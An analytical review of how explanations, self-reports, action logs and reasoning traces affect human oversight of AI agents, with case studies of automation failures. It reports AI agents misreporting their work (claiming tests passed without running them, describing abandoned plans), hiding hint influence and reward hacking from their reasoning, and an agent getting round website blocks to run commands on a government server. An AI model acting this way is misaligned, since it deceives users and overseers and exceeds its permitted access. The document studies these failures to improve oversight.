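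*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) examines people's decisions. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people who received AI advice with explanations performed better on average than people with no help. They performed only slightly better than people who received the same support without explanations, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average gain may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself.

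Chen, summarising research based on the three-level model, is more optimistic. Operators generally performed better with more transparency, and their workload did not significantly increase. The findings may differ partly because Haag's studies concern explanations of AI advice across many fields, while Chen's mostly concern displays for people supervising robots and vehicles, and these displays often show plans and predicted outcomes as well as reasons. Chen also notes that reliability may affect trust more than transparency does, and that predictions of outcomes can lead people to overtrust an unreliable agent.

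Even a real gain in average performance may not justify an explanation in a high-risk setting, because averages usually count every mistake equally. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, accepting a correct output saves one unit of effort, and accepting a wrong one costs 100. An explanation raises acceptance of correct outputs by $a$ percentage points and of wrong outputs by $b$. It is worth having only if

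$$0.95 \times a \times 1 > 0.05 \times b \times 100 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 5.3\,b$$

If transparency raised users' acceptance of wrong outputs by 4 percentage points, it would have to raise their acceptance of correct ones by more than 21 points to make up for the harm. In a test that scored each decision only as right or wrong, a rise of less than a quarter of a point would be enough.

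## Whether a system's account of its own actions is accurate

In most experiments on explanations, a person decided what the system would tell its users. Kox and colleagues wrote the robot's sentence about the dried-up river, and Lehman chose the reasons for reporting a tank. In software agents built on language models, the model that edits files or books a flight also writes the report of what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that research on trust in automation has never had to examine this arrangement, because it assumes that a designer chose what the display shows. An engineer knows what a fuel gauge measures and how it fails, but a model's report has no comparable link to the events it describes.

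### Omissions, errors and false reasons

Suppose the medical officer's vehicle sends this message after a trip: "Blood delivered at 14:20. Took the ford because the bridge was down." It could mislead her in three ways.

| Problem | What really happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The cooler was off for forty minutes, which the message leaves out. | A log of the temperature |
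| Error | The vehicle arrived at 15:10. | A log of positions and times |
| False reason | The planning program chose the ford because it was shorter, and would have chosen it with the bridge open. | Running the program again with the bridge open |

A false reason is the hardest error to notice in a system's account of its actions, because the rest of the account can be true. If a vehicle reports that it took the ford because the bridge was down, both events may have happened even though the bridge was not the reason. The officer reading the report will conclude that the vehicle enters the river only when it has no bridge, but next week it will enter the river again with the bridge open and the water high. The argument for explanation depends on reasons helping people predict how a system will behave in new cases, and a false reason leads her to the wrong prediction.

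### Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared self-reports with action logs in 5,851 real sessions between developers and coding agents, taken from the SWE-chat collection. The logs contained 355,942 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. In each session, the researchers treated the agent's last message as its report. A language model split the report into separate claims, and the researchers' software matched each claim to at most one action, with a model's help when simple rules weren't enough. Omission is the share of actions left without a match:

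$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{all actions in the log}}$$

For example, an agent cleaning up customer records might take ten actions: open six files, merge the duplicates, delete the spare copies, run a check and send a notification. If it then reports "Merged the duplicate records. The check found no problems", it covers two of the ten actions, so omission is 0.8. A report that mentioned only the merge and the deletion would also score 0.8, although it would be far more useful to someone who needed the spare copies back.

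Average omission in the real sessions was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that a report has to be shorter than a log, but the figure mostly measures how short reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions can't score below 0.93, however honest it is. Even a claim about edits to twelve files would count as one match.

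The same applies to their second measure. They gave another model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, and scored the list against the log with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missing and invented items. The average score was 0.202 and the median was 0.143. A list of four correct actions would score about the same as the median, 0.13, against a log of 59. The model was also told not to guess. A developer who knows that agents read files before editing them would recover more of the actions.

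Even so, four sentences give a reader little basis for judging an hour's work, and a report that lacks detail does not indicate that the work went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

Which actions the reports left out matters more than how many. About 1,148 of the actions matched patterns for commands that can't easily be reversed, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't give the share of those commands that the reports left out, which would be the most useful figure for high-risk settings.

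### Reports that follow the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start. The agents in these sessions abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had strayed further from its plan, so abandoning steps was not a bad sign in itself. Many of these deviations were probably justified, as when an agent opens a file and finds that the planned fix won't work.

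The reports were less reassuring. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored each report by taking the share of its actions that appear, in order, in the agent's plan and subtracting the share that appear, in order, in the log. For example, an agent might plan to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stop after the edit and report "Edited the file and ran the tests." Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A positive score means that the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the logged actions.

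Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally match the plan better than the log. But the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to match the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, and the abandoned plan better when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the log contains every planned step in the planned order, then anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, and the score can't be above zero. The score can rise higher as the plan and log diverge. The positive scores in the most divergent sessions are better evidence of drift, because an accurate report on improvised work would match the log instead. The comparison also sorts actions into six broad types, so a report could name the right type of action but the wrong file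 without affecting the score.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often reports contain false claims, but the check failed. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that the matching rules couldn't place, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. The model classified 67% of them as supported, compared with 36% in the hand coding, and the two agreed only slightly more often than chance. The study therefore supports no conclusion about how common false claims are. The hand-coded figure can't be used to estimate this either, because the sample contained only claims that were hard to match.

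One agent reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files but never run them. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a formal proposal to change shared code), but its log contained only commands for looking things up.

About a third of all claims concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug or a passing test. A busy user most wants to know about outcomes, and claims about them are the hardest to confirm from a list of actions.

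### Whether written reasoning shows what drove an answer

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps may not accurately record why the model answered as it did, though readers can easily take them that way. Researchers call the reasoning "faithful" if it includes the factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model describes its reasoning accurately by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a remark that the user believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in an earlier test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

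Young ran the test on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The least faithful model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of the answers it influenced, and the most faithful, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, did so in 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its score better than its size did. Models failed to mention hints about what the user believed almost half the time, which matters for anyone who asks an agent to confirm a decision they have already made.

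The rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

Young also counted relevant keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer is less likely to learn of the hint's influence. Full reasoning is also often unavailable. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any separately recorded reasoning, and the typical entry was 40 characters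 long, which suggests it was a summary.

A model may also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. A user who had seen it acknowledge several harmful hints might assume it would acknowledge helpful ones too.

These experiments use quiz questions and an influence the researchers chose. On a real task, hundreds of details could have affected a decision, and nobody knows which of them the reasoning should mention. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that incomplete reasoning can still help people detect dangerous behaviour. For example, a monitor can stop an agent that writes that it will skip tests, though an agent may also skip them without mentioning it.

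### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also weaken the connection between a model's reasoning and its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

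Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used terms related to hacking, fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts also became 26% more common during the same run, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

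Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, while someone who tracked only the hacking terms would have seen a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The main run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the result to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

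The result also limits how far a user can trust reasoning that looks clean, because she can't tell from the text whether the model took no shortcuts or training taught it not to mention them. Only the developer knows what it rewarded and penalised, and in this case Google applied the penalty by accident. Training may also teach models to leave shortcuts out of their final reports, since developers train them to write messages that people rate highly, but Google's run didn't test that.

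### Wrong explanations for correct driving

Inaccurate explanations can also make people distrust a system that works well. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated driverless car in situations such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. Each participant saw nine situations in three versions. The car drove identically, and correctly, in all three. Only the explanation changed:

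- accurate, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"
- the right action with the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist
- the wrong action and the wrong reason, such as merging right for a cyclist

| Participants' response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
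| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants lost confidence in the car's driving, which hadn't changed. But the reaction may have been sensible. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its cameras or software may have misidentified the person, and a similar error could affect its driving next time. This inference is sound if the explanation comes from the system that steers, but passengers have no way to know whether it does. If a separate program writes the explanations, the inference fails when only that program is wrong.

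Participants' satisfaction and confidence fell by almost half a point more when the car's mistaken explanation described an action that would have caused a crash.

The study measured what people, mostly young adults, said they would do after watching short videos online. Each participant saw the same scene with both right and wrong explanations, which made the errors stand out. The errors were also easy to catch, because anyone could see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian. In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people's judgments moved closer to the score when the charts were wrong in the same direction as the score. Both results make sense if people trust a good system too little after noticing an obvious error in its explanation, and trust a bad system too much when they overlook one. Users will overlook most errors in a software agent's report, since they weren't watching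 when the agent acted.

### How developers check agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them very experienced programmers, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent work and put more effort into setting limits beforehand, agreeing on a plan with the agent, and reviewing the result. When reviewing, many relied on substitutes for reading all the code.

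Some developers treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done. One looked only at the plan and the final result. This is risky if agents abandon more than a quarter of their planned steps. Comparing the agent's report of its actions with the plan is also a poor check, because the two may agree in exactly the cases where the agent did something else.

Others relied on tests. A test result is better evidence than a self-report, provided it comes directly from the software that ran the test rather than from the agent's account of it. The agent that reported passing tests without running them would have fooled a developer who read only its report. Even when code does pass, the result shows only that the code does what the tests check. One participant argued that if people stop reading the code, they must take full responsibility for the tests.

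Many developers also skimmed the agent's summary, its reasoning or a list of changed functions. One described checking that the agent "did the right thing based on what it said", which tests whether its account is consistent but not whether it is true. When developers didn't know the subject, some trusted the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another felt safer when two agents gave similar answers, though such agreement is weak evidence if both use the same model.

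Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. The habits are reasonable for a prototype, and the developers did adjust to the stakes. One who worked on software that other teams depended on read and approved every line. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. Most delegated small tasks. Someone who delegates a day's work has much more to check and may rely on these habits even more.

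### What an action log can add

An action log can reveal omissions and many errors in an agent's self-report. If the agent reports that it sent its changes to a shared server and the log has no such command, the user should check the server before believing the report. This works only if the agent lacks permission to edit the log or turn it off.

Logs can also be incomplete. A single command can start a script that deletes a thousand files, and the log may record only the script's name. Some logs contain too little detail to interpret. GUI-Odyssey, a public dataset of recorded phone tasks, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich considered and rejected, stores each step as a type of action and a screen position, without any text from the agent. A reader couldn't tell from these entries alone whether a tap had closed an advertisement or confirmed a payment. A log held by the agent's developer is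 also little help to the people affected unless the developer shares it promptly.

The greater difficulty is that people don't read logs. At ten seconds per action, a median session of 59 actions would take about ten minutes to review, and longer tasks can have hundreds of actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found basic action records cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, but calibrated trust requires confidence to match accuracy.

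A shorter list might work better. The 1,148 commands that were hard to reverse averaged about one for every five sessions, so a developer could review them all. The surrounding software could pick them out of the log without asking the agent which actions were important. It could also hold each command until the user approved it. This filter would still miss a deletion hidden in a script, or any dangerous action its designers hadn't thought of.

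### Linking claims to evidence

Several research teams have built tools that link each claim in a report to the action supporting it. A user who reads "Updated the billing page" can click through to the edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich argue that claims about outcomes should link instead to the action that verified the outcome. "All tests pass" should link to a test run, and the interface should mark the claim if no tests were run.

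Such links make errors easier to catch, but they don't help with omissions, because an action the report leaves out has no claim to link. The user therefore also needs the log's list of actions. A link can also mislead. It may lead to a real test run that checked only the easy cases, and the user may take the link itself as proof without opening it.

Neither logs nor links can establish why an agent acted. The vehicle's log can confirm that the bridge was down and that the vehicle crossed at the ford, but not whether it chose the ford because of the bridge or because the route was shorter. To find out, engineers would have to change one factor and see whether the decision changes, as researchers do with hints. They could feed the recorded trip back into the planning program with the bridge marked as open. If the program still chose the ford in 19 of 20 runs, the bridge was not the reason,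 even if the message gave it as the reason.

This takes a good simulation, many repetitions for language models, and far more time than an officer has while the vehicle waits at the river. Before deployment, engineers can do it for the most important decisions and tell the officer which of the vehicle's stated reasons were accurate in testing.

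## What wrong actions cost in high-risk settings

Testing a vehicle's stated reasons takes time and money, and so does having a person check what an agent is about to do. How much of either is worth doing depends on how often the system fails and how serious the failures are.

### When skipping the review pays

Suppose a company's agent makes payments, and an employee could review each one before it goes out. Let $p$ be the chance that a payment is wrong, $L$ the loss from a wrong payment, $c$ the cost of a review, and $d$ the share of wrong payments that a review catches. Without reviews, each payment has an expected loss of $pL$. With reviews, it costs $c + (1-d)pL$. Skipping the review is cheaper when

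$$p\,d\,L < c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{c}{d\,L}$$

Suppose a review costs $5 and catches every mistake, and a wrong payment costs $50,000. Skipping review then saves money only if the agent makes a mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 payments. By the rule of three, the company would need about 30,000 payments without an error to show that. If a wrong payment costs only $50, an error rate just under one in ten is good enough. The company could therefore sensibly let the agent send small payments without review and hold large ones for approval.

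Poor reviewers raise the failure rate at which review becomes worth its cost. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the company's employees were no better, a 5-dollar review would be worth its cost only above about one failure in 1,360 payments. This higher threshold wouldn't make the payments any safer. At that failure rate, each payment has an expected loss of about 37 dollars with or without review, including the cost of any review. If a payment is worth only 20 dollars to the company, the company should either improve the review or stop delegating the payment.

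Reviewing every action is also wasteful if most of the danger comes from a few. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If all the serious losses came from those, a company paying 5 dollars per review could check 80 actions in every 10,000 for 400 dollars, instead of checking them all for 50,000. It would need software to recognise the 80, and that software would miss any that looked harmless.

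### Why averages hide rare disasters

The calculation uses expected loss, which is an average, and two very different agents can have the same average. Suppose agent C causes harm of severity 1 on 1% of its tasks, and agent D causes harm of severity 0.25 on 4%. Then

$$0.01 \times 1 = 0.04 \times 0.25 = 0.01$$

In 1,000 tasks, C would do severe harm about 10 times and D would do minor harm about 40 times. Both would get 0.99 on the safety score that Rabanser and colleagues use.

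Dollar losses distinguish C from D better than these weights do. If a severe failure costs $50,000 and a minor one costs $50, C loses an average of $500 per task and D loses $2.

Better weights don't entirely solve the problem, because some losses end the activity. A small firm that deletes its only copy of its records may not survive long enough for its average loss to matter. If each of C's severe failures would close the firm, its chance of surviving 100 tasks is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With D, it would expect four minor losses and stay open. Rabanser and colleagues credit their formula, probability times severity, to a 1981 paper by the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick. But Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing risk to this product, because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to list the things that could go wrong, with a probability and a consequence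 for each.

### What makes a setting high-risk

Whether a wrong action can be reversed can matter as much as how severe it is, and that depends on the backups as well as on the action. In 2025, Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a user's live production database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant told the user that the data couldn't be restored, but it could, which made the harm much less serious than it might have been.

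People can stop a wrong action only if they have time to step in. An employee can hold a payment overnight, but a car may have to brake within a second, so its safeguards must already be built in. Every copy of a program also has the same faults, so a fault in a fleet's software is a danger wherever the fleet operates, while a tired driver is a danger on one street. The software fault can also cause harm many times before anyone understands it.

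The people harmed may also never have chosen to trust the system. A passenger accepts some risk by getting into a driverless car, but a pedestrian in front of it doesn't. Harm to others distorts the break-even calculation when the company doesn't pay for all of it. If the company bears only a tenth of a 50,000-dollar loss, it expects to save money by skipping the 5-dollar review whenever the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If it bore the whole loss, the rate would have to be below one in 10,000. Liability law and regulation exist partly to make the company count the other nine tenths.

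### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a case from conventional automation, because its flight-control software, MCAS, followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Boeing designed it to push the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

In October 2018 an angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta. MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar false reading activated MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

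The Lion Air pilots had little chance of knowing what they were fighting, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about how the software worked. Because of that deception, the FAA left MCAS out of its report on what pilots needed to learn. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, under a deal that deferred prosecution.

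Telling the pilots about MCAS might have prevented the first crash. But the day before, another crew who hadn't heard of MCAS either had the same fault on the same aircraft. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS used and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots flew after Boeing had issued a warning, and they switched off the motor too, but by then the aircraft was going too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand. Information improves a pilot's chances, but it couldn't make up for software that depended on one sensor. Kshirsagar, in *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems*, similarly describes the Ethiopian crash as a problem of automation, human judgement and trust together.

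In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. Fifteen crashes spread over decades may have seemed to leave time for a repair, but nobody can tell from an average rate when the next crash will happen.

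Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. Before it could carry passengers again, Boeing had to make MCAS more reliable by having it compare both sensors and by limiting how often and how hard it could push the nose down. The FAA also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator to improve their knowledge of it.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

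One night in March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

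Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. It then took no action for a full second, because Uber had programmed a delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, which is also dangerous. The designers gave up that second of automatic braking and relied on the employee to make up for it, but the car first alerted her about 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber's test driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety assessment, weak supervision of test drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had earlier cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

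Nobody had told Herzberg about the test on that road, and knowing wouldn't have helped her much. An earlier alert could have helped the employee behind the wheel, but only if the software had recognised the danger in time to give one. So this was mainly a failure of reliability, and it became fatal because the company's backup was a person who had nothing to do unless the software failed.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within days, and the company later sold its self-driving division. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

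### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under the car. She survived with serious injuries.

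It is hard to fault the taxi's driving for the first impact, because it had almost no time to react. It is easier to fault it for the dragging, because engineers whom Cruise hired to examine the crash concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and wouldn't have driven on. The car's software didn't detect the person underneath, so it followed a rule to pull over, which is sensible after a minor collision.

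Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. When they met officials, they played a video of the crash and relied on it to show the dragging instead of mentioning it aloud. According to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. The company also told journalists about the hit-and-run driver but not what its own car did afterwards. The account could be seriously misleading even if each statement in it was accurate. People wrote this account, but an AI agent's report can mislead in the same way if it omits the one action its user needed to know about.

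California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The department said the vehicles weren't safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, recalled 950 of them to change the software, and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety agency. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a further $500,000 for doing so.

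Those fines were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. The crash doesn't fully explain that decision, but a company with its cars off the road is in a poor position to compete.

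### The agent in the Medicare portal

In the most recent case, on 18 June 2026, OpenAI researchers used an internal model as a software agent to look into public spending on medicine, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). When websites blocked its requests, the agent looked for ways round the blocks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts released to parliament, adds that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

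The AI agent found that it could run commands on the Australian government website's server through the public form, without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

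The agent had a goal and pursued it by any means available. A manager doesn't need to tell a human researcher not to break into a government server, but the agent either lacked that unspoken understanding or didn't act on it. A test that scored only results might have counted the run as a success if the agent had returned the right figures.

The harm seems to have been small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics and no individual's data. He added that the system had not been compromised in any way, which seems inconsistent with an outsider running instructions on it. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) describes the portal as holding private information,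 but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described its contents as non-sensitive. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

What angered the government most was the delay. The table uses Australian dates, which put the breach on 19 June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
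| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI did not record the incident until more than half of the 97 days had passed. The company found it while reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs, a review it began after its agents breached another AI company, Hugging Face, in July. A record of the agent's actions existed, but for weeks nobody read the relevant part. Kshirsagar argues that silent failures, in which a system is confidently wrong, are more dangerous than cases where it declines to answer. The breach was silent in a similar way, since nothing stopped and no alarm prompted anyone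 to look.

OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before warning the server's owner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises for both the unauthorised access and the response. Smalley and Greig report that the company waited because it wanted to investigate and give a full account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The server's owner needed to know at once that strangers could run instructions on it, even if waiting for certainty made sense for a company worried about its reputation. A two-line warning would have been enough to start the repair. OpenAI also sent its email to a mailbox for tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours.

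The government was responsible for the last two weeks. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in both timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were poorly suited to recognising a new kind of incident with no attacker.

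OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives its agents stored copies of web pages instead. It also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in a person. The main advantage of both measures is that they don't depend on the agent behaving better. For example, an agent without internet access can't break into a server in Canberra, whatever it concludes about its instructions.

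OpenAI kept its permission to operate in Australia after the Medicare breach, and promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. The government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks or failing to report cyber incidents rapidly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model's harmful conduct. Some Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. Albanese didn't answer directly when asked in November whether the company had escaped charges because it had broken no law.

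### Failures of reliability and failures of transparency

A system that does the wrong thing harms people directly, whereas withholding information harms them by taking away a chance to respond. The second harm therefore depends on who lacked the information and what they could have done with it.

| Case | Who lacked information | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Pilots, before and during the first flight | Switched MCAS off sooner |
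| Uber | The employee in the car, until about 0.2 seconds before impact | Braked or steered, if she had been alerted earlier |
| Cruise | Regulators and the public, after the crash | Taken the cars off the road sooner |
| OpenAI | The portal's owner, for almost three months | Closed the hole and checked other systems |

Better explanations from the machine would have helped in only some of these cases. Boeing needed to describe MCAS in a manual. Cruise and OpenAI needed to tell other people what the companies already knew, and no display or chain of thought would have supplied that disclosure.

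It is hard to tell whether a harmful failure or its concealment damages trust more. Cruise lost its permits after a crash that injured one person, and the regulator criticized the company's honesty as well as its cars. Uber lost permission to test in Arizona after a death, with no comparable complaint about concealment. In the Australian case, the direct harm was minor and much of the anger was about the delay. These cases suggest that concealment can make an otherwise survivable failure much more damaging. But a few famous cases can't establish this, particularly since companies that successfully hide their failures never appear among them.

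Regulators have good reason to react strongly to concealment, even when the failure was small, because they rely on companies' own records to judge how safe a system is. If a company reports ten incidents in a million trips and turns out to have left one out, nobody knows whether the true number is 11 or 50, and the whole record loses value. An honest report of a bad failure makes the record look worse, but regulators can still use it.

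Disclosure of agents' failures in 2026 still depended heavily on developers and the press. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki site earlier in the year, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had published the story (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, Smalley and Greig write. Anthropic announced in July that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but didn't name them. Estimates of agents' failure rates based on public reports are therefore probably too low.

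### What surveys of the public show

Surveys measure general attitudes, which are very different from an officer's trust in one vehicle. A study published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 46% were willing to trust AI systems. Many more used them regularly, so reliance exceeded trust here too.

Rabanser and colleagues report that in a larger 2026 study by Anthropic, with more than 80,000 participants around the world, the most common concern was unreliability, including false statements and the work of checking for them. This fits the experiments in which reliability affected trust more than explanations did. It doesn't show that transparency matters less to people, since complaints about checking are partly complaints about systems that make checking hard.

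The American Automobile Association (AAA) surveys US drivers about self-driving cars every year. In early 2025, 13% said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to ride in one.

Attributing such figures to whichever crash was in the news is risky, as the AAA series shows. The share of drivers who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023, months before the Cruise crash, and was 66% in the first survey after it. The crash may still have kept fear from falling faster, but annual figures are too sparse to show that. Most respondents have never ridden in a driverless car, so their answers are also weak evidence of whether trust matches what the cars can do.

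### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Three of its articles cover much the same ground as reliability, transparency and oversight:

- Article 13 (transparency) requires providers to make a system clear enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output. The instructions must describe its accuracy, its limits and the foreseeable conditions in which it may cause harm.
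- Article 14 (human oversight) requires a design that lets people supervise the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) requires an appropriate level of all three, maintained consistently throughout the system's life. The provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions.

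Article 13 deals more with when a system fails than with the reasons for each decision. A provider could satisfy much of it with a good manual, which the Lion Air pilots did not have. It also serves the organisation that uses the system rather than the people the system affects. Article 86 gives some of those people a separate right to an explanation of a decision.

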